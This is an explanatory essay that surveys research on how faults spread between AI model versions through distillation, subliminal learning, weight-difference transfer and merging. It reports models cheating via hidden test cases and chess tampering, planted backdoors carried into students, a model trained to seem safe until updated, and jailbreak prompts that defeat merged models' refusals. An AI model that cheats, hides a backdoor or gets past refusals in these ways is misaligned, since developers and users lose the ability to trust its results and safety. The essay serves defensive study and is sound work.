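A harmful habit can be difficult to measure even when it is known. METR tried to estimate how long GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, could work on its own, but the model often reached the right answer through shortcuts, such as using hidden test cases, without solving the problem. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. There is no evidence that this habit came from an earlier model, as the goblin habit did. But a developer couldn't keep it out of the next model's training data by searching for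 a word.

A simple check would have been enough to catch the goblin habit. Before reusing a model's answers as training data, OpenAI could have compared their vocabulary with that of an older model's answers and asked someone to read through the words whose use had risen most. Many would have risen for innocent reasons, such as a change in the news. OpenAI already had the crucial count in November, when it was reasonable to leave GPT-5.1 in service because a few extra mentions of goblins did users no harm. But reusing its answers was a separate decision, and the company could have kept those with creature words out of the training data until it knew why the words were increasing, though it would have lost some usable examples.

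Outside developers who train on a model's answers could take the same precaution if they knew about the fault. In September, Pearl (2026) reported in *Be Transparent Only If Asked* that OpenAI now aims to disclose misbehaviour sooner, even before fully explaining or fixing it.

Zhao and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the fault first. It adds a penalty during training:

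total loss = task loss + *w* × *D*

*D* measures how far the model's answers under its default prompt have moved from those of the original model, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets the model change under the training prompt but discourages change elsewhere. In the larger model, the penalty cut the use of "goblin" under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%.

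The researchers also tested the penalty on reward hacking. They trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any answer that came with its own meaningless test. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% under any of the four prompts tested and kept most of its gains in accuracy. A more conventional penalty, which held the model close to its original behaviour under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating but lost much of the accuracy gain.

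The method is promising, but it depends on starting from a sound model, because the penalty preserves whatever the original model did under its default prompt. If a developer had started from GPT-5.5, the penalty would have helped preserve the goblin habit.

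## Traits carried by filtered training data

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because it had words to search for, but some traits leave no such words in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a student model that came to favour owls after training only on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that favoured owls. They used the term "subliminal learning" for a student acquiring a teacher's trait from data that has no meaningful connection with the trait. They released the study in July 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026. The effect matters for distillation because developers often have a teacher write training data, filter out anything objectionable, and train the student on the rest.

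### The owl experiment

The researchers gave one copy of a base model, the teacher, a system prompt about loving owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained something other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never received the prompt about owls. The researchers then asked it in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

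They compared the student with the untrained base model and with a second student, whose teacher had written numbers without the owl prompt. The second comparison is needed because training on numbers might itself change a model's answers about animals. Students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The preference also transferred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

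Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful answers. In another experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only the examples with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closer to real practice than the one with owls, because companies do train models on worked solutions from other models.

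Cloud and colleagues also checked whether their filters had missed something. They asked language models to classify the data, put samples of it into a model's prompt to see if the trait would appear, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. This suggests the numbers did not contain a general hint about owls, since Qwen2.5 could presumably have picked that up too. However, two models with different names can be similar enough for the effect to occur. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI trained from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

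### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student begin with the same weights and that the teacher then takes a small training step, *a*. This is a list of the changes to each of its weights. Now choose any input and look at one of the model's outputs. Let *g* be the list of how fast that output rises as each weight increases. For a small step, the teacher's output changes by approximately

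*g* · *a*

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The student still has the old weights, so *g* · *a* is also the gap between its output and the teacher's. Gradient descent closes the gap by moving each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The student's step is therefore

*b* = *η* × (*g* · *a*) × *g*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the two steps point in similar directions, take their dot product:

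*a* · *b* = *η* × (*g* · *a*)²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. The same is true for several outputs or inputs together, because a sum of squares can't be negative either.

Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's step is (2, 1). For an input where *g* is (1, −3), the teacher's output falls by 1. If *η* is 0.1, the student's step is (−0.1, 0.3). The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but its second moves far enough in the same direction to make the dot product of the two steps positive, at 0.1. If *g* had been (1, −2), the teacher's output would not have changed and the student would have learned nothing.

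If the teacher's step was a gradient descent step towards some goal, a step in a similar direction either brings the student closer to that goal or leaves it where it was. This is why a student could become better at a task it has never seen. But the guarantee applies only to the goal the teacher was trained on. An accidental side effect of the teacher's training could grow or shrink in the student after a single step, depending on the input.

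The proof also requires the two models to start with the same weights. Otherwise, the student has a different *g* from the teacher, and the square becomes a product of two different numbers, which can be negative. Both steps must be small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, and the student must use plain gradient descent. Real training takes thousands of steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales the change to each weight. The theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but only experiments can show how strong it is in practice.

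### The handwritten-digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random starting weights. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that had no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits using only the first ten. They then gave the student the teacher's starting weights and trained it to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a label during training, yet it correctly identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

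The two researchers measured whether each of the student's steps also helped it recognise digits. About 78% did, although the steps were nearly at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The student therefore learned most of what it knew about digits from a slight effect repeated over many steps.

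*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar square for this kind of network and explains why the noise works so well. Noise varies in every direction, so it exercises more of the network than real images do. The paper also shows that having too few spare outputs limits what can transfer.

Traits may transfer less readily through ordinary distillation. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, worked mainly on quantum models but also tested conventional networks that recognised both digits and clothing. They corrupted a teacher so that it confused trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only its answers about digits. A narrow conventional network passed on about 41% of the confusion, and two convolutional networks (a type designed for images) passed on almost none. Zhang and Chen also found that transfer through spare outputs weakened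 once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, as one would expect from a theorem about small steps.

### Does it depend on one method of fine-tuning?

Most experiments on open language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions of change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

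*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The earlier team had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective at the higher ranks.

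Feng and colleagues reported results for each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so an ordinary training run might show less transfer. Their results still undermine the claim that full fine-tuning prevents it. Companies that distil models often have far more than 500,000 examples.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the prompt, and that finding still stands. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A developer who tested the student only without a system prompt could easily conclude that nothing had transferred.

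### More complicated traits

A liking for owls is a simple trait that a developer could produce with one sentence in a prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that it can transfer because it is so simple. The owl prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns to make a similar shift. The researchers tested 16 animals, and the preference didn't transfer for the four whose vectors had no effect on the base model's stated preference. Their account would also explain why such traits rarely transfer between base models, since different models represent the same idea along different directions.

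*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), whose team included some researchers from the original study, later tested traits that are harder to produce with a prompt. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to spelling. Students trained on these answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while students of a teacher without this training scored 26.6%. In a version that trained only the model's attention layers, the students reached 59.8%.

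They also gave teachers a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teachers replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the others. In a third experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for control students.

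For the chess result and the main backdoor result, the researchers trained the student using the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the written numbers alone. A company can do this when it owns both models. When the student was trained on only the written numbers, the backdoor needed 50 times as many examples and appeared in at most 17% of the relevant replies. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfers are possible, but don't claim to know how often these transfers happen in commercial training.

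### How much of a fault transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured what happens when a teacher becomes less willing to refuse harmful requests. They weakened two models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, by subtracting a steering vector associated with refusal. Each weakened teacher then answered the same set of harmless questions, drawn from an initial 1,000, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the normal teacher's answers. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated

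transfer ratio = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − normal teacher's unsafe rate)

A ratio of 0 means none of the damage passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table gives König and colleagues' results, with unsafe replies as percentages. They also tried a weaker setting of −0.05, but it changed the teachers too little for the ratio to be reliable.

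| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Qwen2.5 ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Llama-2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| −0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

The Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had lost almost all of its ability to refuse, while the Qwen2.5 students got worse much sooner. A developer therefore can't apply a ratio from one family of models to another. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 requests, but the change from 6% to 60% is far too large to be chance.

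Not all of this transfer was necessarily subliminal. The questions were harmless, but the answers were ordinary prose, and a teacher with weakened refusals might have given fewer warnings or sounded more eager to comply. A student could have learned those habits directly from the text. For a developer, the practical result is much the same, because a filter for harmful content would have let the answers through. The study also covered only one round of distillation. If the ratio stayed below 1, the fault would fade over successive rounds unless something renewed it, but the study did not test this.

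### Defences during training

Several defences remove a known trait. For example, a developer can leave out of training the tokens that teachers with different traits would have written differently, or remove the trait's steering vector from the student. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limit how far training can move the student in the trait's direction. In one test, this cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

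A developer who doesn't know the trait might try to keep the student close to its base model in general. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concentrates on a penalty that does this by comparing the two models' output probabilities. Results from other studies are discouraging. Kitkana and Arora tried a similar penalty that faded during training, and their student still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% without it. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the weight changes made transfer stronger. They suspect that learning a simple preference lets the student fit the teacher's data with little change, so a student that can change only a little is more likely to learn it. The penalty that limited the goblin habit in Zhao and colleagues' experiments instead restricted changes under other prompts, and it may not help here.

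Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a way to look for a trait that nobody has identified. The same teacher model generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The weight changes needed for each task should differ, while a trait passed on by the teacher should shift every copy's weights in nearly the same direction. The method averages the changes and then reduces the contribution of directions in which the copies differ.

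Suppose three copies move by 9, 5 and 1 in a direction related to programming, and by 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 in a direction related to the trait. The average is 5 for programming and 2 for the trait. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives about 0.5 for programming and 300 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. The developer can exaggerate the change in that direction, read what the model writes to identify the trait, and then subtract the change.

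Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in this way and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. But the method produces a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and a person has to work out what that direction means. It also requires a fine-tuning run for every dataset. A backdoor might be particularly hard to recognise, because exaggerating it may reveal nothing unless someone happens to use the trigger.

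### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can't confirm that a dataset is safe by inspecting it, because the same data may change one student model and have no effect on another. The outcome depends on the student's base model, the number of examples and the training method. Filtering is still worth doing because it removes examples that would openly teach bad behaviour, and it may also catch some hidden signals. Feng and colleagues discuss a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher's preference passes through filtered answers to ordinary instructions, even between different base models. Later investigators found that those answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot.

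The reviewer also needs to test the student, ideally against a control like the ones in these experiments. If a company has just updated the teacher, it can train a second student on the previous teacher's answers to the same prompts. Any clear difference between the two students probably comes from the update and not from fine-tuning in general. Training a second student roughly doubles the training cost, which is expensive for a large model. A cheaper option is to train a trial student with low-rank LoRA on about 10,000 examples before the full run. The trial might give an early warning, since low ranks pick up simple traits most readily, but it could miss traits too complicated for a low rank to represent. None of these studies tried it as a screening method.

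The tests should cover more than the teacher's known faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that students often gained related preferences, sometimes more strongly than they gained the teacher's own. Direct questions can also fail to reveal a transferred preference. Some of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

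The risk is much lower when the teacher and student come from different base models. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%. A developer with doubts about a teacher could therefore use a student from another family, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between families. To judge the risk, the reviewer needs to know which checkpoint each model came from, as the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows. An outside customer usually can't find this out.

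### Do ordinary teachers have faults worth worrying about?

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose and usually made it very strong. A company would not knowingly distil from a model that cheats in every chess game. In the Llama-2 experiment, a teacher that gave unsafe replies to 45% of harmful requests produced a student that did so for only 5%. If most faults in real teachers are milder than that, many may barely transfer.

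However, a developer can use a faulty teacher without meaning to. OpenAI reused outputs from models with the goblin habit before it knew where the habit came from, and Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits while its scores looked good. Both developers had introduced faults unintentionally, though neither case involved dramatic misalignment. Moderate faults can also transfer in some models. When the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe replies to 23% of requests, its student did so for 12%, twice the control's rate, although the sample was too small to be sure of the exact difference. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller, separately trained one, which should reduce the risk. Reusing a model's answers to train its own next version, however, is much closer to the experimental conditions.

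The objection therefore supports matching the amount of checking to the case. If the teacher has passed broad tests and the student has a different base model, little checking is needed beyond the student's normal safety tests. A newly updated teacher that writes data for its own successor calls for a control student and a wider set of tests.

If the teacher has a fault that its tests could not detect, repeating those tests on the student will not be enough. If the fault is discovered later, the developer will need the lineage record to find the teacher's students, including those whose training data passed the filter. Recording which checkpoint generated each dataset takes very little effort at the time.

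## Copying weight changes between model versions

Copying a weight difference takes little compute and doesn't require the original training data, which developers may no longer have. But a weight difference is only a list of numbers, so a reviewer can't read it the way they can read the dataset used in distillation.

### Adding old fine-tuning to a new model

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the simplest approach, which is to take the weight changes that fine-tuning made to the old model and add them to the new base model, with no further training. The method assumes that fine-tuning would have changed the new model's weights in much the same way. It also works in reverse, so a developer can add the changes from a newer model's fine-tuning to an older base model that handles a particular language better.

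The main test used two versions of Meta's Llama, 3.0 and 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. Meta publishes a base model and a post-trained "Instruct" model for each version. The researchers subtracted the weights of the 3.0 base model from those of 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the 3.1 base model. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus 3.0's fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
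|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| ARC (science reasoning) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |

The candidate followed instructions slightly better than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. But it was barely better than Llama 3.0 Instruct at competition mathematics, which suggests that it also inherited the limits of the older fine-tuning. Adding the newer fine-tuning to the older base brought its MATH score to 44.7%.

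They also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct in three languages, with about 15,000 examples per language, and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual knowledge test, the newer model's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

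Transfer can also fail badly. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, an open model, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and added the resulting weight changes to the other checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the weight change from the fourth checkpoint raised its score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% it reached when fine-tuned directly. Adding the change from the second checkpoint instead lowered its score to 17.3%. Transfer worked best when the two models were linearly connected, meaning that models on a straight line between their weights also perform well.

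Further fine-tuning repaired this failure, raising the score from 17.3% to 78.7%. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that developers who regularly release new versions add the latest difference to each new base, fine-tune the result, and calculate a new difference to carry forward. On the third checkpoint, this method scored 67.0%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it also carries forward any fault that survives the fine-tuning, and a mathematics score is unlikely to reveal such a fault.

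The main experiments did not test safety. This is a significant gap, because the difference between a base model and its Instruct version presumably includes training to refuse dangerous requests. The results show that instruction following transferred well, but they do not show whether refusals transferred too.

### Matching up the weights

Simple addition relies on each weight having the same function in both models, which may not be true if the models were trained differently. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change a network's output, so two networks can learn similar features in different positions. For example, unit 1 might respond to stripes and unit 2 to circles in the old model, and the other way round in the new one. If fine-tuning made the old model more sensitive to stripes, copying the weight changes position by position would make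 the new model more sensitive to circles.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the weight difference before adding it, a technique known as re-basin. They find the reordering by comparing the weights of the two base models, which requires no data. In each attention layer, where the model relates parts of its input to each other, their method first pairs up the "heads" that work in parallel, then matches the units within each pair. Matching all the units at once could mix units from different heads and change what the layer computes. Developers can use the same reordering for every difference they copy between those two base models.

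The researchers tested reordering on two versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, trained on different datasets. Adding the weight changes without reordering cut accuracy by 22 percentage points on house numbers and 7.6 points on satellite images. With reordering, accuracy rose by 3.6 and 5.0 points. Reordering was better at preventing damage than at transferring the skill. Accuracy on satellite images rose only from 49% to 54%, while the original fine-tuned model scored above 95%.

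Rinaldi and colleagues also tested each candidate on a set of images unrelated to its new task. Simple addition lost up to 16.5 points on these images, while the reordered version lost at most half a point. This is a useful regression test, although it measures general ability and not safety.

Some of the same researchers later tried another approach in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025). They calculate a few gradients on the new model, which show how its weights would need to move to improve at the task, and use the signs of those gradients to filter the weight difference from the old model. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) extend transfer to models whose layers have different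 sizes. As these methods improve, a model's different internal layout will protect it less from a faulty weight difference.

### Why a test on one model doesn't cover another

Suppose a model has only two weights and behaves safely as long as their product is at most 1. The old model's weights are (0.5, 1), so the product is 0.5. An update adds (0.4, 0), which brings the product to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The developer tests the updated model and finds it safe.

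The new model's weights are (0.5, 1.5), and their product is 0.75, so it is also safe. But the same update raises the product to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is unsafe. Both models were safe at the start and the update had passed its test, so the developer could easily assume that the updated model would be safe too.

The update raises the product by 0.4 times the second weight, which the update itself doesn't change. With a first weight of 0.5, the most that the developer can safely add to it is

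1 ÷ (second weight) − 0.5

or 0.5 for the old model and about 0.17 for the new one. More testing of the old model wouldn't help, because the problem depends on a number found only in the new one. A mathematical proof that the update was safe on the old model would have the same limitation.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows a similar problem in a real language model. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B to seem safe until someone updated it. Fine-tuning it on harmless data then caused a large drop in its safety scores, even when the data contained none of the examples from that earlier training. The scores were still low after hundreds of training steps. Two models can therefore pass the same tests and respond very differently to the same update, but the paper doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

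A developer should therefore rerun the safety tests on the combined model and compare the results with those of the old fine-tuned model it will replace. Comparing it with the new base model could be misleading, because a base model with little or no refusal training is easy to beat on these tests. With open models, often nobody makes either comparison. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that there is no mechanism for evaluating a released model's derivatives before people use them.

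### When useful fine-tuning weakens refusals

A weight difference may contain a safety regression before anyone copies it. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this can happen when all the training data are harmless. A model sometimes refuses a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Fine-tuning the model to answer such questions may also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones.

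The researchers took 100 harmless instructions with their answers and prepared four versions of each instruction, each of which the model was more likely to refuse than the last. The answers stayed the same. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set for 250 steps, then gave every copy 520 harmful requests. Another model rated the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

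| Training set | Instructions refused before training | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Version 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Version 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Version 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after training on the original instructions. Since the answers and amount of training were the same in every case, the wording of the instructions must have made the difference. But the researchers ran each version only once, so the small gap between versions 2 and 3 may be due to chance.

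Wang and colleagues built larger sets of this kind, with 1,000 examples each, and their content filter flagged none. Fine-tuning on these sets raised the harm score to between 2.08 and 2.82 in three models, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 for ordinary data. The 8B model would have seemed normal in everyday use, since its refusal rate on ordinary requests rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%.

The researchers designed this data to cause the effect, and ordinary data did little harm. But a real project could resemble the experiment. For example, a hospital whose model keeps refusing legitimate questions about drug doses might fine-tune it on good answers to them. The hospital could first give the training questions to the unmodified model and count the refusals. This would take little time, but a high count wouldn't prove that the data was dangerous. In some of Wang and colleagues' other tests, the model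 initially refused most of the training instructions, yet training on them hardly affected its response to harmful requests. The count is more useful for deciding when to test refusals more thoroughly.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, took other people's fine-tuned versions of two small models from the sharing site Hugging Face and compared each with the official instruction-tuned version. They used 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. A panel of three language models judged the replies.

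For Llama 3.2 1B, the eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official version, but one of them was Meta's base model from before instruction tuning, which isn't derived from the official version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and the other seven range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

The four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B showed no safety loss on average, but their individual results varied widely. A programming model's safety score fell by 13.5 points. Another model's score rose by 18.5 points, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have mistaken this for a clear improvement.

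These averages don't show how common the problem is among public models, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the items, so small differences in the scores mean little. The large differences between individual models are more informative, and suggest that neither a derivative's base model nor its stated purpose is a reliable guide to its safety.

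### Merging several fine-tuned models

Merging uses the same arithmetic to combine several skills in one model. If *w* stands for the base model's weights and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two weight differences, the merged model is

*w* + *λ*₁*d*₁ + *λ*₂*d*₂

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ control how much of each difference to add. Some methods first remove small changes or settle disagreements about whether a weight should rise or fall.

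Weight differences that are safe separately can be unsafe once merged, as with the combined changes in the GPT-4o update. The two-weight example starts from (0.5, 1). Adding (0.4, 0) gives a product of 0.9, and so does adding (0, 0.8), but adding both gives 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging an aligned model with a misaligned one could produce an unsafe model. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 merged models from three open base models. They added either a harmless mathematics skill or the changes from a model whose refusals had been removed, using four merging methods at five strengths. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests.

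Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 20% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 17%. Adding the mathematics skill lowered both rates, to as little as 9% and 7%, though the researchers attribute most of the drop to how their judges scored copyright requests. Mistral 7B started out much less safe, at 48%, and both kinds of merge raised its rate, to between 51% and 65%. The merging method made little difference. The researchers concluded that how much merging harms safety depends on the base model, as the two-weight example would suggest.

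They also tried two attacks on some of the merged models. In the first, a program searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. On a sample of 50 requests, this raised compliance from 10% to 28% for a Qwen mathematics merge, but only from 6% to 12% for the equivalent Llama merge. The second attack used six publicly known jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's refusals. It succeeded 66% to 76% of the time against Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% of the time against Llama's. Gemma 2 9B looked safest in the ordinary test after merging, complying with only 2% of requests, but the jailbreak prompts raised this to 60%.

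The original models already had this weakness. The same prompts worked on the original Gemma 64% of the time, and the automated search succeeded more often against the original Qwen than against its mathematics merges. A gate that only tested for regressions would therefore have passed these merged models. To reject them, a developer would also need a limit on how often an attack may succeed, whatever the previous version's score. Even 50 attacked requests per model would have revealed weaknesses this large.

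A merged model can also keep one safe behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak attempts and another to classify medical requests by how harmful they were. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreak attempts, close to the refusal model's 88%. Their accuracy at classifying harm was at most 12.9%, compared with 77% for the classification model.

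The refusal update was four to five times larger than the classification update in each layer, probably in part because its training set was much bigger. The two updates didn't point in opposite directions. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on a training set the same size as the classification model's, three of the four merging methods still lost the classification skill. The fourth reached 20% accuracy on classification but refused only 29.2% of jailbreak attempts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the merged models may often have failed to answer in the required form. The experiment covers only one small model, but it shows how a company that tested only refusals could lose a harm classifier without noticing.

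Counting refusals can be misleading. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that began with a refusal and then gave some of the requested help. A test that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count these replies as safe.

Some developers merge a fine-tuned model with its base model to undo side effects of fine-tuning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the share of base weights grew, the merged models scored as less safe on a test of toxic language, until their scores levelled off near those of the base models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base model, which is already public.

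The measurements broadly support this, but it isn't guaranteed. In the two-weight example, models with weights (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2) are both safe, with a product of 0.8, but their average, (1.2, 1.2), is unsafe, with a product of 1.44. A company replacing a fine-tuned model can also take little reassurance from the argument, because it needs to know how much safety it would lose compared with the version its customers already use.

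### Repairing a model afterwards

A developer can try to repair an unsafe candidate instead of rejecting it. Ma and colleagues remove the part of a weight difference that affects refusals before adding the rest. They find the relevant directions by comparing the base model with a public copy that someone has modified to stop it refusing. For example, if a difference were (3, −2) and only the second number affected refusals, the repair would change it to (3, 0).

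The repair worked well when the unsafe update came from a model altered in the same way as that public copy. In Qwen, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 46% to 18%, about the same as the original model, without reducing performance in mathematics. But it had almost no effect when ordinary fine-tuning had removed the refusals, lowering the rate only from 47% to 45%. It also failed to undo a smaller loss of refusals caused by harmless training data. A developer who doesn't know how a model lost its refusals can't rely on this repair.

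Han and Takahashi instead strengthen refusals directly. They compare the official model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction, *v*, associated with refusing. If *W* is a table of weights in one layer, the repair adds

*λ* × *v* × (*v*ᵀ*W*)

where *v*ᵀ*W* picks out the part of the layer's output that lies along *v*. With *λ* = 0.2, that part becomes 20% stronger and the rest stays the same. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and developers can use the result on any derivative of the same base model. They can also detach it later, which makes rollback easy.

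Han and Takahashi used the eight Llama 3.2 1B models to compare this with two earlier repair methods. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and RESTA adds a weight difference meant to restore safety. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Repair | Safety | Cyber safety | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
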